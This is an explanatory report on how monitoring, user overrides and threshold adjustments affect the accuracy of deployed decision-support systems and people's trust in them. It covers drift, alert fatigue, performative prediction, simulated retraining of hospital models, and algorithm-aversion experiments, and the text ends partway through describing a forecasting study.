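# Feedback loops in deployed decision-support systems: does letting people adjust the system sustain their trust?

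## How a feedback loop around a decision-support system works

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation and leaves some or all of the decision to that person. A hospital's prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly. A retailer's forecasting software proposes how many units of a product to order, and a buyer accepts or changes the number. A caseworker in a public office may see a risk score beside an application. Such software can be wrong from the start or become wrong after years of working well.

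Organisations that run decision-support systems are often advised to keep measuring how the system performs, show users evidence about its data and workings, and let people correct it. These steps are meant to keep the system accurate and maintain users' trust. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice for confident, wide-spread AI adoption". However, a step that improves either accuracy or trust may not improve the other.

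Some systems run on rules that people wrote. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes these rules as IF-THEN statements that the software checks against a patient's data. For example, a rule described in ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, in line with a national guideline. ONC is the US health department's office for health information technology, which sets certification rules for medical record software. Other systems learn from past cases. The official US definition of these systems, in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, covers technology whose models derive relationships from training data and produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation.

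A pharmacist who finds a bad rule in a rule-based system can read it and ask for a different number in it. A learned model may have thousands of weights and no single line to change, so people often correct it indirectly, for instance by adjusting its alert threshold or changing the examples it learns from.

### One turn of the loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which people observe a system's results, judge them, change the system in response, and then observe the new results. The user is the person who receives the system's advice. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, such as a hospital or a retailer. The developer builds the software and often maintains it. A large operator may be its own developer.

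The loop begins with monitoring, the repeated measurement of a system's inputs, outputs, errors and use after deployment. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that developers mostly test systems in controlled conditions before release, and that those tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in real work. The operator's analysts often do the measuring, with or without the developer's help, although Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" among the open questions. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, suggests that a hospital might measure false positives and false negatives, performance in subgroups of patients, missing data, the volume of alerts, how often users override them, response times and safety events.

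Analysts also look for drift, a change in the data, or in how the data relate to the outcome, that makes a model less accurate. For example, a hospital may admit older patients, buy a new scanner or code its diagnoses differently, so that the records the model receives no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. Written rules also need updating as medical practice changes.

Errors are hard to measure. To count missed complications, someone must later find out what happened to patients for whom the software gave no warning. A correct warning can also lead to treatment that prevents the complication, which makes the warning look like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records then learns from data that its own warnings have altered.

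Next, someone has to show the measurements to people who can use them. The operator may show a committee a chart, or place evidence beside each recommendation for the user. Much of this information has to come from the developer, who knows what went into the training data. Under the US certification rules in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), record software had to give selected users plain-language descriptions of a predictive system's purpose, training data and known limits. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a deregulatory rule of October 2026 removes that requirement. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

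Users judge one output at a time, while a manager or committee looks at the pattern across many. An override is a user's decision to reject or replace one output, and adherence is the share of recommendations that users follow. Override counts can be hard to interpret because they don't include the users' reasons. A doctor may have dismissed a warning because it was wrong, it came too late, or a queue was forming. Many systems therefore prompt users for a reason, which Sutton and colleagues think is a good idea if the prompt is short and optional.

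Aldosari names four responses to a judgement that something is wrong. The operator can have the model recalibrated, which corrects its risk estimates so that, for example, about 20% of the patients it rates at 20% risk have the complication. The developer can retrain it on newer or better-labelled cases. The operator can also restrict it to the patients for whom it still works, or withdraw it.

The last step is to measure again, since a change that fixes one fault may cause another. Staff can do some of this measuring before users see the change. The hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* tests new alerts in "silent mode", where the software runs in the background and staff learn how often an alert would fire and how accurately. The same method would work for changes to existing alerts.

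### What people can adjust, and who may do it

A setting is anything a person can change about how the system behaves. An override changes one decision and leaves the system as it was, so the same unwanted warning can return the next day. The table lists the changes from smallest to largest.

| What changes | Example | Who usually has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A buyer orders 80 units where the software proposed 100 | The user |
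| The allowed range of an output | The software may not propose more than 500 units | A manager at the operator |
| An alert threshold | The warning appears at 30% risk, up from 20% | A committee or work group at the operator |
| The inputs or their weights | The model no longer uses a patient's postcode | The developer, with the operator's experts |
| The training data | Specialists relabel old cases before retraining | The developer; experts or users supply the labels |
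| The system as a whole | The hospital switches the model off | The operator's management |

Most users can reject advice but cannot change what produces it. Under the 2024 US text, record software must let "a limited set of identified users" activate and configure decision support, and ONC explains that the user's organisation chooses them. A cancer service described in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* divided the authority further. Work groups chose the first alert criteria for patients' questionnaires and adjusted the thresholds as needed, while a committee of clinicians, statisticians, software staff and administrators met monthly and approved significant changes. Such caution is reasonable because a new threshold affects every patient and colleague on the ward, whereas one doctor's override affects one patient.

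*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes several ways to change the model itself. In the simplest, people label new cases or correct the model's mistakes, and the developer adds these to the training data. Someone can also change the weight of an input directly, but this requires either a simple model or a good understanding of a complex one. A third way is to correct the model's explanations. If the software highlights the words that led it to file a text under "sport", a user can strike out the irrelevant ones, and the model then updates to fit the corrected explanation. Recommender systems often learn from what people click instead of asking for feedback, so a person may change the system without deciding to.

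Researchers distinguish outcome control, the ability to change a system's outputs, from process control, the ability to choose how the system is built, such as its inputs or training algorithm. Some systems also have placebo controls, which are settings that appear to work but don't have their stated effect.

### Feedback for insight and feedback for action

Feedback on a decision-support system can be for insight or for action, depending on what happens after the user gives it. People collect, display or report feedback for insight without changing the system, as when a nurse clicks "not useful" on a warning and the click ends up in a monthly chart. With feedback for action, an identified person changes or withdraws the system and then checks the result. For example, a named pharmacist might read the same click, raise the alert threshold and count the alerts again a month later.

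A paragraph in the 2024 US text requires record software to let users comment on rule-based interventions, and to make the comments available for selected staff to export, together with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. It does not require anyone to read the export or change a rule because of it, and it does not cover predictive models. Aldosari goes further and wants users' reports of errors and unsafe recommendations to inform improvements to the system.

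Insight can still be useful when nobody changes the model. A doctor who learns that a model performs poorly on children can make better use of its advice by giving it less weight for children.

### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

Trust is a user's attitude that the system will help when the situation is uncertain and the user has something to lose. This definition follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, and researchers still use it, for example in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A worker may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too much time. A clerk who distrusts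 a score may still follow it because a manager checks adherence.

It follows that trust and reliance need different measurements, a point that *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) presses on researchers of explainable AI. Questionnaires and interviews suit an attitude, and observed behaviour suits reliance. One behavioural measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

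Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measures how far the person moved toward the advice, but not whether they moved out of confidence, haste or obedience.

More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. (Recalibrating a model is different and concerns its predicted risks.) Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples, overtrust kept the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* from intervening after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship sailed off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, paper-mill workers distrusted automated controllers, rejected them and lost the possible benefits. People can also trust one function of a system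 and not another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A doctor might rely on a program's dose calculations but double-check its diagnoses.

### A worked example: moving a threshold

In an invented example, a hospital's model gives each of 1,000 patients a risk score for a complication, and 50 of them develop it. The software alerts a nurse whenever a score passes a threshold. The hospital compares two thresholds.

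| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 135 | 68 |
| Complications caught | 40 | 30 |
| Complications missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 38 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 44% |

Both columns use the same model and the same patient scores, and only the cut-off differs. Nurses may well trust the higher cut-off more, because it interrupts them half as often and a larger share of its alerts are correct, even though it misses twice as many patients. They see each false alarm, but a missed patient produces no alert, so they may never connect the patient's complication with the software.

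Functional specificity matters here because raising the threshold makes an alert more trustworthy but the absence of an alert less so. At the lower threshold, 10 of the 865 patients without an alert (1.2%) have the complication. At the higher threshold, 20 of 932 (2.1%) do.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. The higher threshold classifies 94.2% of patients correctly and the lower one 89.5%, but software that never raised an alert would score 95%, because 950 patients have no complication. The choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Raising the threshold avoids 57 false alarms but misses 10 more patients with complications, so the lower threshold is preferable if a miss does more than 5.7 times the harm of a false alarm.

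That calculation assumes that nurses answer every alert. Sutton and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many insignificant alerts start to dismiss alerts regardless of importance. If nurses acted on a random 60% of alerts at the lower threshold and 90% at the higher, they would reach 24 of the patients with complications in the first case and 27 in the second, so the setting they trust more would also protect more patients. A hospital can't tell from the nurses' trust alone whether the higher threshold protects more patients or fewer.

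A good threshold can also stop working well when complications become rarer. Suppose better surgery halved the complications to 25, and the model at the lower threshold still caught four in five of them and raised an alarm for one in ten other patients. It would catch 20 complications and raise about 98 false alarms, so only 17% of its alerts would be right, with no change to the software.

### The claim in five links

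The claim that monitoring, evidence and adjustment sustain trust depends on five links, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Monitoring finds faults. A hospital that records false alarms but never traces missed patients will find only half the problem.
2. The evidence reaches users. A committee may study a chart that nobody on the ward ever sees, or send the ward figures that a busy nurse cannot use.
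3. Adjustment improves accuracy. People may correct a real error. They may also override sound advice, or raise a threshold because the alerts annoy them.
4. Adjustment raises trust. This can happen without any gain in accuracy, as a successful placebo control would show, and a developer can improve a model overnight without users noticing. Correcting a system also brings its errors to the user's attention, which may provoke algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the person, especially after seeing it err.
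5. The trust lasts. A user who has just moved a slider for the first time may feel differently after six months of alerts. If the model has drifted in those months, a user whose trust has not changed now trusts it too much.

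## What theory and simulation predict

### Why a say in the system might raise trust

Research on automation and research on fair procedures both give reasons to expect that people will trust a system more if they can adjust it.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Adjusting a system can teach people about its process. For example, a buyer who narrows the permitted range of an order and sees the proposals change learns something about how the software works. Trust also tends to be sturdier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

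Adjustment may also help people tolerate known faults. Lee and See review experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large fault of constant size. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. A planner who knows that a program underestimates every operation by ten minutes can add ten minutes and keep using it.

Trust and reliance reinforce each other. People rarely use a system they distrust, so they see little that might change their minds. Lee and See think this can turn a small difference in initial trust into a large one, as one operator uses the automation and comes to trust it while another works by hand. Being able to adjust a system might keep a doubtful user involved long enough to find out how good it is. The same loop can produce too much trust, because people check highly trusted automation less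 often and so miss some of its faults. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

Psychologists who study fair procedures use "voice" to mean a chance to state one's views before someone else decides. Honeycutt and colleagues summarise a 1995 study of decision-making teams by Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, in which people placed more trust in a leader who considered their input. Giving input that the leader then ignored reduced trust. Honeycutt and colleagues report the same pattern from a 1996 paper by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke, but that paper measured judgements of fairness and people's performance, so it is better evidence about fairness than about trust.

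Voice, the chance to express an opinion, may matter less to people with little power. In two experiments, Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007, *Procedural justice in authority relations*) found that voice affected people's judgements of a procedure less when their outcomes depended strongly on the authority's decisions. They argue this is because people in this position assume the authority may not consider their views. A caseworker whose manager checks whether they follow the system's recommendations might likewise expect little from a comment box.

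Findings about human leaders may not carry over to software. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions and that trust in a machine, unlike trust between people, is not mutual. A program cannot take someone's opinion seriously, but the people who run it can, so the voice effect may depend on how they behave. If they collect comments and change nothing, they risk losing trust they would have kept by never asking. Even when they do respond, users may think they haven't. Honeycutt and colleagues note that users become frustrated when they can't see how their feedback changed a model, and that they may expect bigger and faster changes than the model's design allows.

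### When an adjustment improves accuracy

None of these reasons for trust requires the adjustments to be any good. Whether they are can be worked out from the model's errors.

Suppose a retailer's model forecasts demand. Let e be the model's error, meaning actual demand minus the forecast, and let a be the amount a buyer adds to the forecast. The error after the adjustment is e − a. Writing E for the average over many forecasts, the change in mean squared error is

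E[(e − a)²] − E[e²] = E[a²] − 2E[ea]

Any adjustment to the forecast adds E[a²] to the mean squared error, an amount that grows with the square of the adjustment. Moving the forecast in the right direction reduces the error by 2E[ea]. The adjustment helps only if 2E[ea] is larger than E[a²].

If the errors and the adjustments both average zero, E[a²] is the square of the adjustment's standard deviation, and E[ea] is the correlation between a and e times their two standard deviations. Adjustment then helps only if

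correlation > (standard deviation of a) ÷ (2 × standard deviation of e)

With standard deviations of 4 for the adjustments and 10 for the errors, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.2 for adjustment to reduce the mean squared error. The table gives this error after adjustment; without adjustment it is 100.

| Correlation of adjustment with error | Adjustments of SD 2 | Adjustments of SD 4 | Adjustments of SD 10 |
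|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 116 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 100 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 76 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 52 | 40 |

A buyer with a little useful knowledge can improve the forecasts with small changes but make them worse with large ones. At a correlation of 0.2, adjustments with a standard deviation of 4 don't reduce the squared error, but halving every adjustment would cut it by 4%. This supports limiting how far users can move an output, at least until someone has checked how good their adjustments are.

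The correlation has to come from something the buyer knows and the model doesn't, such as roadworks outside the shop. If the model already allows for a public holiday and the buyer adds more stock for the same holiday, the adjustment will probably make the forecast worse. The buyer's confidence is a poor guide to the correlation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. An operator that records the original forecast, the adjustment and the eventual result can calculate the correlation instead.

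Correcting a constant bias is easier because the buyer doesn't need to know which forecasts are worst. If a model's forecasts are always 10 units too low, adding 6 to each reduces the mean squared error from 100 to 16, and any constant addition between 0 and 20 helps. A change to a setting can therefore be worthwhile even when the same person's case-by-case overrides are not. But a buyer who habitually adds 5 units to unbiased forecasts "to be safe" increases the mean squared error by 25.

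Squared error is the same whether a forecast is 10 too high or 10 too low, but a retailer may lose more profit from one error than from the other.

### Over-correction and delay

People who change a setting in response to each new result can make a sound system worse.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, illustrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. The marbles scatter even when the funnel points straight at the target. Suppose someone moves the funnel after every drop, by the full size of the miss and in the opposite direction. Let the target be 0, let s be the funnel's position, and let r be the random miss on each drop, with variance σ². The marble lands at s + r. After the first drop, the new position is

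s₂ = s₁ − (s₁ + r₁) = −r₁

and the second marble lands at r₂ − r₁. The two random misses are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Moving the funnel has doubled the variance, and leaving it alone would have kept it at σ².

A hospital does the same thing if it raises an alert threshold after a week with many false alarms and lowers it after a week with a missed patient, when both weeks were due to chance. Smaller corrections add less variance. If the person corrects only a fraction k of each error, the variance settles at 2σ² ÷ (2 − k), or about 1.11σ² when k is one fifth.

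Small corrections, however, remove a real fault slowly. If the funnel points 10 centimetres to the left, correcting the full miss removes the bias after one drop but leaves the extra scatter, while correcting a fifth of each miss takes about three drops to remove half the bias. The right step depends on how much of the miss is noise and how much is a real shift. Averaging several weeks of results before changing anything helps to distinguish the two, but it delays the response.

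Delay causes a different problem, because an analyst may correct the same fault twice. Suppose a lasting change pushes every weekly result 10 units too high, and the analyst corrects the full miss but receives each result a week late. Without random variation, the misses repeat the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 indefinitely. The setting is right in week three, but the analyst then receives week two's result and corrects again for a fault that is already fixed. With random misses added, the swings grow. The loop settles only if each correction is smaller than the full miss when the delay is one week, or smaller than about 62% of the miss when it is two weeks. Hospitals may wait a month or more to learn whether a patient developed a complication, so frequent large changes to a threshold are particularly risky there.

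Users' trust also lags behind changes in the system. Lee and See describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which a fault affected trust most immediately and less as time passed. An equation with this kind of lingering effect accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. Lee and See argue that the delay in trust makes reliance unstable. A doctor may still be rejecting advice because of a fault that the developer repaired a month ago, and someone counting those rejections could wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

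### How a loop spoils its own data

The calculations so far assume that the records reveal the model's errors. Once staff act on a prediction, they may not.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a complication. The software flags anyone at 25% or above, staff treat every flagged patient, and the treatment halves the risk. The records then show complications in 20% of the group. If the developer retrains the model each year on the previous year's records, this happens:

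| Year | Predicted risk | Does the software flag the group? | Complications in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

Each retrained model describes its training data correctly, but all its predictions are wrong by the end of the year. A patient's risk is 40% if nobody treats them and 20% if the software gives a warning and staff respond to it. A nurse deciding whether to treat the patient needs to know the risk without treatment, which is 40%.

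Keeping the older records delays the failure. If the developer pools a year of records from before the software with every year since, and each year has the same number of patients, the predicted risk stays at 25% or above through four years of use. It then falls to 24%, the software stops flagging the group, complications rise, and the average goes back over the threshold. From then on, the prediction stays around 25% and the group gets no warnings in one year out of four.

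### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They note that when people ignore this effect, it looks like ordinary drift, and that developers routinely respond by retraining the model.

In the example above, the patients stay the same and only their outcomes change, which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls outcome performativity. Predictions can also change the inputs. Applicants who learn how a public office scores its forms may fill them in differently. Researchers call this strategic classification.

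The theory describes a model by its parameters θ and writes D(θ) for the data that arise once people use that model. Retraining picks the parameters that have the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the current model produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ(current))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces once deployed gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable model's. A developer who retrains until the model stops changing may therefore not have found the most accurate model.

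The flagged patients have no stable prediction, because any figure of 25% or more leads to 20% complications and any lower figure leads to 40%. The predictions can settle if staff respond gradually. Suppose the share of patients they treat equals the predicted risk, so that a prediction of 40% leads them to treat 40% of the group. Complications then fall to 32%. Retraining gives a prediction of 32%, which leads to 33.6% complications. The next retraining leads to 33.3%, where the rate settles.

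Perdomo and colleagues proved when this happens. Retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl) and

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. For squared error in this example the right-hand side is 1. Each extra percentage point of predicted risk lowers complications by 0.2 points, so ε is 0.2 and the loop settles quickly.

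A stable model can still lead to poor outcomes for patients. At the stable prediction of 33.3%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but staff treat only a third of the patients. Treating all of them would reduce the complication rate to 20%. Stability and optimality are both defined by the loss on predictions, which reflects patients' health only if someone builds it into the loss.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that without strong convexity, or when predictions strongly affect the data, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. Its main result covers learning methods with low regret, which over time do nearly as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. These methods reach a form of stability however the predictions affect the data, but only in the mixture of models deployed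 over time. Similarly, the average in the pooled records above settles near 25% while the group's warnings keep switching on and off, so whether a patient in the group gets a warning still depends on the year.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review that shares its main title with the field's original paper, describes a model in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust and so change how strongly they respond. Retraining still converges in that model if the response is not too sensitive. The link between trust and data is awkward for a hospital, because a good model's warnings alter the records most when staff trust them and act on them, and barely alter them when staff ignore them.

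### A simulation of retrained hospital models

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated how large the effect might be in intensive care, using data from about 130,000 admissions to Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their study first appeared in 2022 as *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* and was published in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. The patients and their measurements were real, but the researchers simulated the use of the models and its consequences.

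In the first scenario, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, trained the model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They changed a chosen share of the correctly predicted deaths, from 5% to 75%, to survivals, as if a warning had led staff to save the patient. They also recorded deaths for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, to represent neglect of people with low scores. Then they retrained the model with the altered records included, reset its threshold so that it caught 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

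In the second scenario, staff used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. By preventing some kidney injuries they also prevented some deaths, and the researchers then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the Mount Sinai training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. The simulation changed 18 of those 404 deaths to survivals when 5% of the kidney warnings succeeded, and 185 when half did.

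The table gives each mortality model's specificity, the share of surviving patients for whom it correctly raises no alarm.

| Mortality model | Share of correct warnings that prevent the outcome | Specificity without altered records | Specificity with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained once | 5% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Average over all retrainings | 5% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Average over all retrainings | 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
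| New model, after use of the kidney model | 5% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| New model, after use of the kidney model | 50% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

After one retraining, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%, even though only one in twenty of its correct warnings had prevented a death. The model's ability to rank patients declined less. The probability that it rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings.

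The loss probably occurs because the deaths staff prevent are ones the model could recognise. Once those patients count as survivors, the records contain similar-looking people with opposite outcomes, and the remaining deaths are harder to spot. Catching 90% of them requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. Nurses would notice those alarms and might well trust the updated model less than the old one, even though the old model's success caused the problem.

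The drop from 0.44 to 0.27 comes from a single update, and results varied widely between periods, so the average drop from 0.60 to 0.48 is a better guide. The size of both drops depends on how often staff are assumed to follow a warning and how often doing so is assumed to save the patient. Hospitals rarely know these rates in advance. The simulation also covered only models that give a yes-or-no answer. It provides strong evidence that retraining can backfire in this way, but only weakly indicates how large the drop would be at a particular hospital.

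In a third scenario, staff used the kidney and mortality models at the same time and nobody retrained either. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition, so the other prediction, made earlier, no longer applied. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, they invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. The share of kidney predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all relevant predictions after a change in treatment, though they admit collecting the new data is expensive.

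They also tested repairs for the first two scenarios. One gave the model an extra input recording whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for that patient. The model relied on this input too heavily and did worse on future patients. Another removed patients whose earlier predictions had been acted on from the training data, which left even fewer examples of an already rare outcome. In the first scenario, the repairs mostly restored the precision of the alerts but not the lost specificity. In the second, when warnings were often effective, the repairs made no noticeable difference. The published paper concludes that no single way of updating a model seems to work everywhere.

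A model can also lose accuracy if it is not retrained. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts at emergency triage whether a patient will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, its accuracy averaged 83.0% and fell mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average to 85.9%, and retraining every three months did no better, at 85.7%. The result probably differs from Vaid and colleagues' because this model ran on past records that its predictions could not alter. Retraining therefore corrected for real changes, not for effects of the model's own predictions.

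### Telling a failing model from a useful one

An operator has to know which of these situations it is in before retraining, and the usual performance figures may be misleading. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) kept an existing hospital model unchanged and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged, with some of those treatments preventing the bad outcome. The more often staff intervened and the better the treatment worked, the worse the model scored against the resulting records, although its real predictive ability stayed the same. The researchers warn that a hospital that takes these scores at face value might update or abandon a model that works.

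*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) examines models that harm patients but still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well after deployment. Suppose 60% of a group of 1,000 seriously ill patients die with intensive treatment and 80% die without it, while 20% of a healthier group die. Doctors see the model's poor forecast for the seriously ill group and withhold intensive treatment because they think it is pointless. Deaths in that group rise from 600 to 800. The model now separates the two groups better than before, and retraining it on the new records gives a prediction of 80%, which makes the doctors more confident in their decision. That prediction is performatively stable because acting on it keeps the death rate at 80%. The paper also finds that a fall in a model's ability to separate patients can be a sign that its use is helping them.

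Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to log which predictions staff act on, and how and when, which would resolve some of this confusion. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid asks government agencies to issue guidelines and adds that the findings apply equally to predictive models outside health care. The mechanism probably applies in any setting where advice changes outcomes, but the simulation covered only intensive care.

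With a log, analysts can try to estimate what would have happened without the warning. For example, if every flagged patient received a treatment that trials have shown to halve the risk, a recorded rate of 20% implies an untreated risk of 40%. In practice, staff may treat the patients who look sickest first, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a useful treatment look harmful. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* proposes methods from causal inference, which adjust for such differences. These methods generally work only if the records contain whatever influenced the decision to treat, and they may omit a nurse's impression that someone looks unwell.

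Holding out cases avoids that difficulty. The operator picks a small share of patients at random and withholds their warnings from staff, so their outcomes reveal the risk under ordinary care. In the example with a 40% risk, holding out 100 patients would give an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, enough to tell 40% from 20%. But about 20 of those patients would have complications that a warning would have prevented. A hospital could defend that while it is still unsure whether the warnings help. Once it knows that they do, correcting the records for the treatment's known effect is the better choice.

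## Experiments in which people adjust a system's outputs or settings

Several experiments have tested whether people use a system more when they can adjust it. Most follow the design of one set of forecasting studies, in which people can adjust a model's forecasts.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the problem that these experiments are meant to solve. They asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

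Most participants chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Algorithm aversion appeared after they had seen it make errors, so it is not the general dislike of algorithms that the name suggests. An organisation that monitors a system and shows users the results may therefore make them less willing to use it, because almost any useful model makes errors and good monitoring reveals them.

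People tend to think that algorithms weigh information more consistently than humans do, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone with these beliefs might generally accept an algorithm's advice but want to be able to step in when a case looks unusual.

### The original experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the student's favourite subject and home region. A statistical model used only the same nine facts. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

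Three of the four randomly assigned groups had to choose, before they started, between using the model and relying only on their own forecasts. When using the model meant accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked, 73% chose it. The remaining group did not have to choose, but saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as much or as little as they wanted.

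The people who had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all made larger errors than those in the other three groups, mainly because more of them forecast alone. In the group that saw every forecast and could change it freely, nobody's average error was more than 28 percentiles. Seeing the model's forecast first probably kept their own close to it.

The comparison slightly favors adjustable models, because choosing the model commits people to less when they can overrule half of its forecasts. Study 2 mostly avoids this problem by allowing only very small changes. In that study, 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid jobs, did the same task. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it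 was 2. All three groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately than the group that could not.

The size of the permitted change therefore hardly mattered within this range. With about 208 people in each group, the 3-point gap between the loosest and tightest limits has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a tight limit may still deter a few people. Participants who chose the model made smaller changes than they were allowed, averaging 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the three limits. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. They did not test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10.

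The published article has three studies, but an earlier working paper by Dietvorst and colleagues has four. Studies 3 and 4 of the working paper became Studies 2 and 3 of the article. The article's main text omits the working paper's Study 2, which had a less favourable result. In that study, 1,040 people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, with help from a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Again, 47% chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 75% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks and 77% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely.

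People who could change 10 forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than those who could change nothing. Those who chose the model moved these 10 forecasts by an average of 4.2 ranks, almost as much as the model's average error. People who could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks moved them by 1.8 on average and were slightly more accurate than those who could change nothing, though that difference may be due to chance. Both kinds of control made people more likely to choose the model, but only the limit on the size of each change kept them from making its forecasts much worse.

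Letting people adjust forecasts may not address a problem specific to algorithms, because people seem reluctant to commit to any imperfect advice they cannot change. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's forecasts, and described both as equally inaccurate. Letting participants change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the earlier participant's from 21% to 41%.

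### Satisfaction and continued use after feedback

In Studies 1 and 2, people chose the model before they used it. Study 3 examined what people did after using it and learning how well they had done. The researchers assigned 818 people on Mechanical Turk to one of three methods for 10 forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Participants then rated the method, learned their average error and their earnings, and chose a method for 10 more forecasts.

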